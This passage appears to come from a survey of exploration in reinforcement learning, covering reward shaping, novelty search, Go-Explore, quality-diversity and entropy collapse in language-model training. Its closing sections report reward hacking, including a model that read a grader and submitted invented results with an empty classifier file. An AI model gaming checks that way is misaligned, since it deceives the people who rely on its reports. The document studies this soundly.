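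In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score in a commercial ice hockey game, with extra reward for moving the puck closer to the goal and for taking promising shots. Of twenty independent runs, nine ended in one strategy and eleven in another. Fuchs and colleagues attribute this to the two strategies being clearly superior, but without runs that leave out the extra rewards, we can't tell whether shaping played a part.

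### Rewards for reasoning steps

Reward is also sparse when language models learn to solve mathematical problems, since a checker can only mark the final answer. A process reward model, usually another neural network, provides more reward by scoring each step of the solution.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added such scores to the reward for a correct answer and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It did worse than a model rewarded only for correct answers. Its solutions kept getting longer, with steps that were just a single word or an emoji. These steps scored low but above zero, at about 0.12 in one example, where the whole solution earned 146. If the scores count at full weight, nine such steps are worth more than the 1 point for a correct answer.

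As in the bicycle example, the model could collect reward indefinitely without getting closer to the answer. Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. One subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lower the total reward but not raise it. The other rewards only the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. These differences largely cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so extra steps can't raise the total without limit. Both fixes made training more stable in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

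*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum, so a solution scores only as high as its worst step. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.4. A filler step that scores 0.5 would raise the sum from 1.3 to 1.8 but leave the minimum at −0.4. In experiments on three models, training on the sum collapsed almost at once. The process reward model gave high scores to the steps in which a model planned its solution, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem. Models trained on the minimum did about as well as those trained on checked answers and took 30% as many training steps.

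Using the minimum can also reward a model for stopping early. In the example, leaving out the faulty third step raises the minimum to 0.8. Cheng and colleagues saw responses shrink to a single step or none. They got their best model by also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

Partial credit can also create an ordinary trap. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a problem whose answer is 117. It gives 1 for the correct answer and 0.6 for 118, the result of one known oversight. If a model always answered 118, switching to a method that scored 0.2 whenever it failed would lower the model's average reward if the new method were right less than half the time. But the paper reports that its reward, which also penalizes repeated steps, helped models that almost never solved the problem at first.

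Several recent systems build their step rewards as differences in potential, but the guarantee that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged often doesn't fully apply. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, calls the theorem a soundness argument rather than a full guarantee, because it applies the reward to whole responses and rescales it within groups. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) states that its reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but its shaping rewards add up to a bonus for the finished response. Since that bonus varies between responses, the final potential isn't zero, and cancellation alone can't ensure that the ranking stays the same.

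### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is not to shape the reward. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With only a penalty per step and a large reward at the end, it learned more slowly than with a shaped reward but reached the same performance. This works if the agent sometimes succeeds by chance, but the rarity of the reward doesn't reliably predict whether that will happen. When *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) removed up to four unrewarded moves from a small map, a larger share of the moves earned a reward, yet random explorers reached the exit less often.

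A curriculum keeps the true reward but starts with easier versions of the task, like the staged objectives in evolutionary robotics. *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (Randløv, 2000) proposed changing the simulated world instead of the reward. For example, a designer might start with a bicycle that hardly tips over and gradually make it harder to balance. This can't reward an agent for riding in circles, but the designer still has to choose the right stages.

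Potentials can also express stages. In one of the tests that Klassen describes, Ng, Harada and Russell's agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Their potential was

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) · t

where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by t/5, even if it lies in the opposite direction from the goal. The agent gets credit for a stepping stone and can't collect it twice, but only because the designer knew the stepping stones and their order.

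Learned shaping is meant to reduce the need for domain knowledge. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a vision language model to produce its potentials. If the conditions of the potential-based shaping theorem hold, the model's mistakes can slow learning but can't change the best policy. Rewards that language models write freely lack this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses paid at every step can favour longer episodes or delay finishing. The content of the potential also matters. In *SLOPE* (2026), potentials that rewarded novel situations or varied actions did reasonably well on simple tasks, but complex tasks needed a signal tied to progress.

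Another option is to fade out the shaping reward by multiplying it by a weight that falls to zero during training. The agent ends up with only the true reward, so a bonus for circling eventually disappears. Fading doesn't help an agent that is already in a dead end and has almost stopped exploring, because the true reward there is zero whatever it does. Sibling Rivalry partly avoids this problem because its reward becomes the true reward as the agent learns to reach the goal, rather than on a fixed schedule.

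### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

Goldberg's definition of deception has no direct counterpart in these cases. A schema's average score matters because crossover can pass on its fixed bits together, but a gradient method that trains a single policy has no crossover. Individual weights in a neural network also don't have a stable meaning the way bits in a string do. Calculating which weight patterns score well on average would therefore do little to predict where a gradient update will lead.

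Takeover times don't apply to a single policy either, but a policy can still lose variety as its choice of actions becomes less random. In the pixel task, the agent stopped using the one action it needed. A method that learns only from its own attempts then gets almost no further evidence about that action. Trott and colleagues found that DQN, an algorithm that can keep trying random actions and reuse old experience, gradually learned the task after they gave it rewards during the episode as well as at the end.

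## Novelty, archives and diversity in deep reinforcement learning

Early experiments with novelty search used networks with at most a few hundred connections. From 2017, researchers combined novelty, archives and diverse populations with methods that could train much larger networks. They often tested these combinations on tasks with a dead end near the start, similar to the earlier deceptive mazes.

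### Novelty in evolution strategies

An evolution strategy moves a network towards those of its noisy copies that earned the most reward. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made novelty count as well. If copy i has noise εᵢ, reward Rᵢ and novelty Nᵢ, the program changes the network's parameters by

α · (1/n) Σ [w Rᵢ + (1 − w) Nᵢ] εᵢ

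where n is the number of copies, α sets the step size and w is the weight on reward. The program measures novelty against an archive, as in the original novelty search. With w = 1 this is an ordinary evolution strategy (ES). NS-ES uses novelty alone (w = 0), and NSR-ES weights the two equally. NSRA-ES starts at w = 1, lowers w by 0.05 whenever 50 generations pass without a new best reward, and raises it again after a new best.

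They tested these methods on a simulated humanoid controlled by a network with about 167,000 parameters. The descriptor was the robot's final position. In one version of the task the ground was open. In the other, a three-sided enclosure stood in front of the robot and the reward was the distance it travelled forward. These are the median rewards over ten runs (the two tasks have different scales):

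| Task | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |
| With the trap | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |

Agents trained with the ordinary evolution strategy walked into the enclosure and stayed there in every run. Agents trained with NSRA-ES also walked in, but they got out because the algorithm gave more weight to novelty when reward stopped improving. On open ground, where the reward was not deceptive, searching for novelty alone earned about a quarter less reward than the ordinary strategy.

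The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty, because the three novelty methods each trained five networks in parallel and the ordinary strategy trained only one. Once some of the five were stuck in the enclosure, the others would be rewarded for going around it. Conti and colleagues leave separating the effect of novelty from that of training several networks to later work.

They also tried 12 Atari games, with the contents of the console's memory at every time step as the descriptor. Novelty alone beat the ordinary strategy in only two games. NSR-ES, the equal mix, beat it in all five games where the ordinary strategy had converged too early. In one of these, Seaquest, a submarine shoots fish and has to surface for air. Surfacing means giving up points for a while, so the ordinary strategy learned to sit at the bottom and shoot until the air ran out, for a median score of 960. NSR-ES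 learned to surface and scored 2,329.7.

NSRA-ES also scored 960. It changed w, the weight on reward, so slowly that w was still at least 0.8 after 200 generations. When Conti and colleagues let w change every 10 generations, NSRA-ES did as well as the equal mix.

None of the four methods scored a single point in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to perform hundreds of precise actions between rewards.

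### Curiosity and the noisy television

Most work on exploration in deep reinforcement learning took a different approach, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations during an episode instead of comparing whole behaviours afterwards. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues used prediction error as the measure of unfamiliarity. A network f predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's reward is the size of the error:

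‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is what the agent sees, aₜ is its action, and φ turns the next image into a shorter list of numbers. As the network learns to predict these numbers for a place, the reward there disappears, much as a behaviour loses its novelty once it is in an archive.

Agents trained only on one version of this bonus scored higher than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. In Breakout, hitting more bricks makes the remaining pattern harder to predict, so the agent collects points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus works because game designers reward players for finding new things. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the bonus would work on tasks that nobody designed to be explored.

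The bonus has a well-known weakness, which is that it keeps rewarding the agent for observing randomness it can never learn to predict. Suppose that a television shows 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 every time, however long the network trains. The error in an ordinary corridor falls towards zero, so the agent eventually gets the largest bonus by watching the television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this as confusing uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge with uncertainty that is part of the environment.

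Burda and colleagues created this situation in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with one it usually learned to reach the goal every time. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still succeeded after long training.

An early remedy, which *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, rewards the agent for reductions in prediction error rather than for the error itself. Another is random network distillation, from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), also by Burda, Edwards and colleagues. One network has random weights that never change, and a second learns to reproduce its output for each image the agent sees. The bonus is the second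 network's error. The second network doesn't have to predict the future, so a television that repeats a few channels should soon produce little bonus, although one with endless new images might continue to produce it. With this bonus, an agent scored above the human average in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations and occasionally finished the first level.

Novelty search has a similar weakness, since irrelevant measurements in a descriptor can make worthless behaviour look new. A curiosity bonus spares the designer from choosing a descriptor but gives them less control over what counts as new. *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches by using an episode's total prediction error as the fitness in an evolution strategy. It reports that this method, which needs no hand-made descriptor, achieved better results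 than MAP-Elites in mazes and robot control.

### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argue that exploration bonuses fail for two further reasons, which they call detachment and derailment.

Detachment means losing track of a promising place. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, then happens to wander into the eastern one and explores all of it. By then it has used up the bonus on the path back to the western frontier, and its network has probably forgotten how to get there, so nothing leads the agent back to the unexplored half.

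Derailment happens when an agent fails to return to a place it has already reached because the random actions meant to find new places also push it off the route. If the route takes 200 precise actions and each has a 1% chance of being replaced by a wrong one, the agent arrives 13% of the time. If that chance is 5%, it arrives about once in 28,000 attempts.

Go-Explore stores the places it reaches in an archive. It treats similar situations as one cell, for example by shrinking the game's screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels. It then repeats four steps:

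1. It chooses a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. It returns to that cell without any exploration.
3. It explores from there, usually with random actions.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with the route to each. If it has found a better route to a known cell, with a higher score or fewer steps, it replaces the old one.

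The archive resembles the grid in MAP-Elites, but Go-Explore extends stored routes instead of mutating stored policies. The easiest way to return to the end of a stored route is to restore a saved simulator state. The search then produces only a list of actions, which might fail if anything in the game changed. A second phase therefore trains a network to imitate the best routes under random disturbances.

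Pitfall shows why it helps to keep low-scoring places. The game has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so ordinary agents learn to stand still or move back and forth near the start. Go-Explore can keep a cell that it lost points to reach, because it doesn't compare that cell's score with the score at the starting position.

The updated version in *First return, then explore* (2020), by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, had these average scores:

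| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells from game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| The same, without restoring saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The game knowledge consisted of the player's room and position, plus the level and keys in Montezuma's Revenge. This knowledge raised the score about 40-fold in that game and 15-fold in Pitfall, so the choice of cells mattered as much as the choice of descriptor does in novelty search. With similar knowledge, the 2019 version had scored 666,474 in Montezuma's Revenge and 59,494 in Pitfall.

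The need to restore saved states is a serious restriction, since a real robot can't jump back to an earlier moment. In the last row of the table, a trained policy travelled back to each cell instead. Its scores were far lower, but they beat every earlier algorithm and were still rising when training ended. This version also has to revisit places reliably, which is difficult if the agent first got there by luck.

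A test with a simulated robot arm gives better evidence that returning matters. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for success. Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with an agent that received a bonus for visiting rare cells, and defined cells the same way for both. Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves. The other agent never earned the reward, even with 50 times as much experience, and reached only a fraction of the cells. Go-Explore could restore saved states and the other agent couldn't, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of remembering places from the benefit of returning to them without having to navigate there.

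### Quality-diversity with policy gradients

MAP-Elites normally makes new solutions by random mutation, which works poorly on networks with many parameters. *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Pierrot, Flajolet and colleagues, 2020) replaced mutation with two kinds of gradient update. Its algorithm, QD-PG, takes policies from the grid and trains half of them for higher reward. It trains the other half on a second reward, which measures at every step how far the agent is from places the population has already visited.

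One of their tests, Ant-Trap, puts a four-legged robot in front of three walls that form a dead end. The robot earns reward for its forward speed. To get past the trap, it first has to stop running straight ahead. The averages over five runs were:

| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| QD-PG | 1,540 |
| PGA-ME (grid, reward gradients and random mutation) | 1,455 |
| Grid with reward gradients only | 1,139 |
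| TD3 (a standard policy-gradient method) | 1,131 |
| SAC (a similar method that also rewards random actions) | 1,075 |
| Random network distillation | 1,014 |
| Grid with diversity gradients only | 1,014 |
| Grid with gradients of the summed rewards | 1,013 |

A grid of policies was not enough alone, because gradients that followed only the task reward kept leading the policies into the trap. PGA-ME's result shows that random mutation already provided most of the missing variety. Adding the task and diversity rewards together worked no better than using the diversity reward alone. Pierrot and colleagues think the two rewards pull the network in opposite directions and cancel out, whereas separate updates for each reward let a policy first move away from the trap and later learn to run fast.

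The advantage over random mutation was larger when the same robot had to navigate a maze. QD-PG finished within 1 unit of the goal on average, and PGA-ME within 18. NSRA-ES came within 2 units but needed about 250 times as many steps of experience as QD-PG. The gradient method requires that visiting new places during an episode tend to produce new behaviour, as measured by the descriptor. Pierrot and colleagues found this hard to arrange for ordinary walking tasks.

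### A population that repels itself

A grid with thousands of cells is expensive when each cell holds a large network. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a small population with no archive. Their method, RePPO, starts from SQUAD's score for a whole collection, which rewards quality and penalises pairs that behave alike. They prove that policy k can follow the gradient of this score by ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

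W_k · r + c_k · m

where r is the task reward and m is a list of measurements at each step, such as which feet are on the ground. The vector c_k points away from similar policies. If another good walker uses its left foot slightly more than policy k does, then c_k makes each step on the left foot cost policy k a little reward. The program recalculates c_k as the population changes. Unlike potential-based shaping, this extra reward is meant to change which policy is best.

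The exact formula turned out to be unusable. The weight on the task is

W_k = 1 − ½ Σᵢ √(fᵢ / f_k) exp(−‖b_k − bᵢ‖² / ℓ²)

where the sum runs over the other policies, f is quality, b is behaviour and ℓ sets the range of the repulsion. If all N policies are equally good and behave identically, every term in the sum is 1 and W_k = 1 − (N − 1)/2. With more than three policies this is negative, so the reward pays each policy for getting worse at the task. Hedayatian and colleagues found that this made training collapse, and they fixed the weight at 1.

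Experiments compared RePPO with several quality-diversity methods on four simulated walking tasks, using 32 policies. The score multiplies the average quality of the competent policies by the effective number of different behaviours among them. RePPO scored highest on all four tasks, though one rival matched it on HalfCheetah. Repulsion lowered the average quality, since some policies had to use slower gaits, but the best policy in each population stayed close to the best from independent training.

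None of the walking tasks contained a trap, so they test whether RePPO can produce variety but not whether variety helps it find better solutions. Seaquest is a better test of whether variety helps. Policies that learned from the screen without repulsion all patrolled near the sea floor, as Conti and colleagues' ordinary strategy had. Repulsion pushed some policies into shallower water, and in four of five runs the best policy operated just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy.

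The last test fine-tuned language models to solve mathematics problems. Each population had five members, which shared one frozen model and differed only in a small set of added weights:

| Model and training | Correct on one attempt | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, independent | 42.3% | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 |
| Granite-4.1-3B, independent | 56.0% | 1.03 |
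| Granite-4.1-3B, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 |

RePPO's members were easy to tell apart and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. But the descriptor measured the use of code, mathematical notation, formatting and explicit checking, and Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that the members differed mostly in presentation rather than strategy. Together they solved about as many problems as the independently trained models. The experiment shows that repulsion works at this scale, but not that it helps a language model solve problems it would otherwise miss.

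### When a language model's answers lose variety

Most reinforcement learning of language models trains a single model. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question, checks them, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. During this training, the model's entropy usually falls. Entropy measures how uncertain its choice of the next word is:

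H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the possible words and p is the probability of each. Four equally likely words give an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. Researchers call an early and severe fall entropy collapse.

A simplified example shows why this can happen even when several methods are correct. Suppose that a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 30% of the time, and gets it wrong the remaining 10%. The program keeps one adjustable number for each of the three, and a higher number means a higher probability. The average policy-gradient update to each number is proportional to

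p · (r − r̄)

where r is the reward and r̄ = 0.9 is the average reward. A's number rises by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B's by only 0.03. A therefore gains on B although both earn the same reward, and it keeps gaining as long as some answers are wrong. Under roulette-wheel selection, two equally fit kinds of candidate would keep their ratio on average, and only chance would eliminate one of them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise traces the collapse mainly to words in answers that scored above average.

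*No Free Lunch* (2025) reports a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such training runs:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is performance and a and b are constants for the run. As entropy falls, performance rises, but it can't exceed b − a, its value when no entropy is left. If the formula holds, a model that uses up its entropy early has little room to improve afterwards. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the timing matters. Runs with low entropy throughout ended with worse performance, whereas a difference only in the final steps had little effect.

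More randomness doesn't reliably solve the problem. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), sampling answers at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, delays the collapse in entropy but doesn't prevent it. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which entropy grows so large that noise overwhelms the learning signal.

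Accuracy on one attempt can hide the loss. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model has the higher pass@1, 50% against 10%. But its pass@128 is still 50%, while the second model's is almost 100%.

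Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, measured both on BIRD, a set of questions that a model must translate into database queries. They also counted how many of the original model's correct strategies survived training, judging strategies by the structure of the query:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@128 | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.3% | 73.6% | – |
| GRPO, SetPO and DPH-F | 52–56% | 68–69% | 34–39% |
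| MaxRL | 52–56% | 73.7% | 34–39% |
| EliteReplay | 52–56% | 74.8% | 62% |

SetPO gives extra credit to answers that make their group more varied in meaning, yet its success rate within 128 attempts (pass@128) fell as much as plain GRPO's. MaxRL, which gives hard questions more weight, recovered the lost pass@128 but did not restore the lost variety of strategies. It produced 6.2 different correct strategies per question in 128 attempts, compared with 9.1 for EliteReplay.

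EliteReplay uses MAP-Elites before training. It prompts the model for solutions that use many different approaches, checks them, and keeps the shortest correct one in each cell of the archive. During training, 5% of the weight in the objective goes to reproducing these solutions. The archive never changes, so it protects variety the model already had rather than searching for new stepping stones. Some of that variety was still lost. On questions with two valid readings, the original model produced correct queries for both within 128 attempts in 37.0% of cases, compared with 27.0% for EliteReplay and 14.2% for the best other method.

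### Rewarding new answers

Many recent methods add a bonus for variety to the reward. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses based on uncertainty in word choice, differences in meaning, unusual internal activity in the model, and random network distillation.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that such a bonus can do harm. They added random network distillation to DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. The answers became more varied, but accuracy in mathematics fell slightly and the model got worse on tests of general knowledge. They point out that because the reward covered only mathematics, a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still score highly.

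They therefore split the work between two copies of the model, an explorer and a student. The explorer trains with the bonus, and a filter keeps only its answers that are correct, complete and free of repetition loops. The student learns from at most 500 of these answers and then trains on correctness alone, so the explorer's damaged weights never reach it. In tests on three small models, this method beat DAPO on both one attempt and 64 attempts, even when DAPO trained for four times as many steps. Running several rounds with more than one explorer helped further.

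The explorer's bonus applies only to correct answers. When Punjwani and Goldblum also gave it for wrong ones, training became unstable, because the model could earn reward by writing novel nonsense. *ExTra* (2026) has the same restriction, and so does *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), which rewards correct reasoning to which a frozen earlier version of the model assigns low probability. Anakewat, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, use a softer form of the rule for robots, which gives more weight to variety among skills with a high estimated value.

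This is essentially minimal criteria novelty search, and it has the same limitation. On a problem that the model never solves, no answer earns the bonus, so novelty can't lead the search through wrong answers to a right one. When none of the sampled answers is correct, *ExTra* uses a separate mechanism that generates new answers from a prefix, the opening part of an answer. Text is well suited to restarting because a program can store a partial answer and continue from it repeatedly, much as Go-Explore restores a saved game.

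### How far the comparison with premature convergence goes

Entropy collapse and premature convergence both happen when a search keeps reinforcing its early successes. A method that has become rare gets few chances to be reinforced, like the action that switched on pixels in Trott and colleagues' task. Which methods are lost can also be arbitrary. Moussa and colleagues found questions where training settled on an approach that the original model had rarely used.

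In both evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning, the obvious measure of variety can be misleading. Different genomes can produce the same behaviour, and two answers with different wording may use the same method. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* finds that the relation between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task. Low entropy can mean that the model has converged too early, but it can also mean that the model has learned the right answer.

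An evolutionary search usually starts from random candidates that are nearly all useless, so it has to build up useful variety. A pretrained model can already produce many correct methods, which lets EliteReplay fill its archive before training begins. But training can make the model lose this ability, so strong pressure for novelty is riskier for a pretrained model than in a maze, where the random network controlling the robot has no general knowledge to lose.

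A single language model also has no population in the usual sense, because the answers it samples to a question all come from the same weights and the program discards them after the update. Training can't protect a rare method by giving it a niche, as crowding or MAP-Elites would, because any change to the weights can affect every method. EliteReplay's stored answers, Punjwani and Goldblum's separate explorers and RePPO's added weights each restore part of what a population provides.

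Variety can be worth keeping even when the search isn't stuck. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that variety is the rational response to uncertainty about what the reward should be. If a question has two plausible readings, a set of answers that covers both is safer than a set that covers only the more likely one.

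## When better exploration finds unintended optima

A search that escapes more local optima can also reach more solutions that nobody wanted, as happened with the robot arm when a longer reach raised its score from 10 to 14. Researchers in evolutionary computation have long known of such cases, but they mostly treated them as bugs to fix and passed them on as stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand accounts from researchers, published after a request that drew 90 submissions.

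### Surprises from evolved solutions

They sorted the accounts into four groups. In the first, the fitness function failed to capture what the researcher wanted. In the second, evolution exploited a bug in the software or hardware. The third group contains legitimate solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations, and the fourth contains solutions that resemble those found in nature.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

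Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that could jump. The first score was the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, so a tall tower could score well without moving. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and some creatures improved almost tenfold. They were long poles with heavy tops that kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air.

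If a walking creature could have averaged a higher speed than a falling one, Sims's creatures were stuck at a local optimum. Otherwise, falling over was an unintended optimum, and a broader search would only have found it sooner.

Researchers used MAP-Elites to find gaits for the six-legged robot that learned to recover from damage. One cell in the grid was for gaits in which no foot touched the ground, and the researchers assumed that it would stay empty. The search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The researchers welcomed this result because they wanted as many different working gaits as possible.

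In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm only to push a small box around. MAP-Elites found a way to hit the box that forced the fingers open, and the gripper then held the box firmly. This solution was inventive in the same way as the previous one, but it defeated the purpose of the experiment. Both solutions met the stated requirements. They differed in whether they did what the researchers wanted, which the program had no information about.

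In 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter reported that evolution strategies had exploited two bugs in the Atari game Q\*bert. In one, the agent lures an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The game awards points for the enemy but doesn't deduct a life, so the agent can repeat this until the run reaches its limit of 100,000 frames. In the other, the agent completes the first level with a particular sequence of moves. The platforms then blink, the game never moves on to the next level, and the agent keeps gaining points. According to Lehman and colleagues, this second bug raised the highest score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

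We can't tell from these accounts how often evolved solutions go wrong, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and chose the best ones. The accounts also don't show that unusually good exploration was responsible for the surprises. The Freiburg team got its Q\*bert result with a simple version of a decades-old method.

Keeping varied solutions may limit the damage from an exploit. Falling works best for tall creatures, so a search for the fastest creature could return only tall ones that fall. MAP-Elites with height as its descriptor would find those too, but it would also keep the fastest short creatures, some of which might crawl. The designer could then discard the tall ones. This wouldn't help with an exploit that works for every kind of solution, such as an error in measuring speed.

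### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether people can control the creativity of open-ended search, which keeps producing new things instead of optimising towards one goal. They distinguish the experimenter's ideal objective, which includes not causing harm, from the explicit incentives that the algorithm selects for. Agents that learn can also develop their own incentives. For example, biological evolution selects for survival and reproduction, which human hunger helped with in the past, but hunger now contributes to obesity.

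In ordinary search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, as in novelty search, the incentive is often a guess about which conditions will lead to something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues expect this indirectness to make the results harder to control.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't consider every departure from the explicit incentive a failure. Humans can question their own desires and pursue justice or art, and they argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from this ability to go beyond what evolution selected for. The example offers limited reassurance, however, because we judge the outcome by human values, which evolution helped to produce. An agent from another open-ended search might go beyond its incentives in ways humans would not welcome.

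Examples from breeding and ecology are mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia did great ecological harm without solving the problem that prompted their release.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose several experiments, including a benchmark for "selective discovery" that would use the Innovation Engine. The program would receive two lists of image categories and have to produce good images for every category on the first list without ever producing a good one for any category on the second. In a simpler version, novelty search would have to find as many new policies as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

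The simpler version of such control might remove useful stepping stones. In the original maze experiments, robots that ran into walls were among the first stepping stones, so a search that had to avoid every crash would lose them. The image version is less strict, because a poor image in a forbidden category could still be the ancestor of a good image in a permitted one.

The paper offers few confident recommendations. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) develops the argument further, pointing out that guidance that works early in an open-ended search may become ineffective later, so people have to keep updating it.

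### Separating exploration from other causes

A direct test of whether more exploration leads to more reward hacking would change only how varied the search's attempts are, keeping the model, the reward, the number of attempts and the strength of the updates the same. Otherwise, a more capable model might hack more because it can carry out exploits that a weaker one can't, and longer training might provide more chances to find an exploit. Optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training favours high scores, also affects how fast an exploit spreads once the search has found it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats faults in the proxy and optimisation pressure as separate causes.

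In the best-known early experiments, in 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on deliberately faulty proxy rewards. They varied the size of the agents' networks, the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward. None of these changes isolates the effect of exploration, and the agents were far simpler than today's language models.

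Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, found reward hacking in 26.4% of expert-labelled episodes for the algorithm A3C and 17.8% for SAC. They attribute A3C's higher rate to its aggressive exploration. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and SAC is a poor example of an algorithm that explores little because it explicitly rewards random actions.

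A larger gap appears in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gives language models a command line and multi-step jobs that they can complete honestly or by a shortcut. One job is to prepare data, train a classifier and report how well it works. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checks submissions, worked out that the program never loads the classifier, and submitted invented results with an empty file in the classifier's place.

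DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models tested, at 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining, had a rate of 0.6%. After pretraining, R1-Zero was trained mainly by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and hacking, but not a test of a single variable, because all of their training after that point differed. Reinforcement learning could have made R1-Zero more persistent, better with tools or more focused on passing checks. The benchmark also measures finished models, so we can't tell from it whether exploration during training led to the difference.

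How often models cheat also depends on the task and its test environment. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut the exploit rate by 87.7% without reducing the success rate. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses hacking only while they can still solve the task honestly.

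### Exploits need stepping stones too

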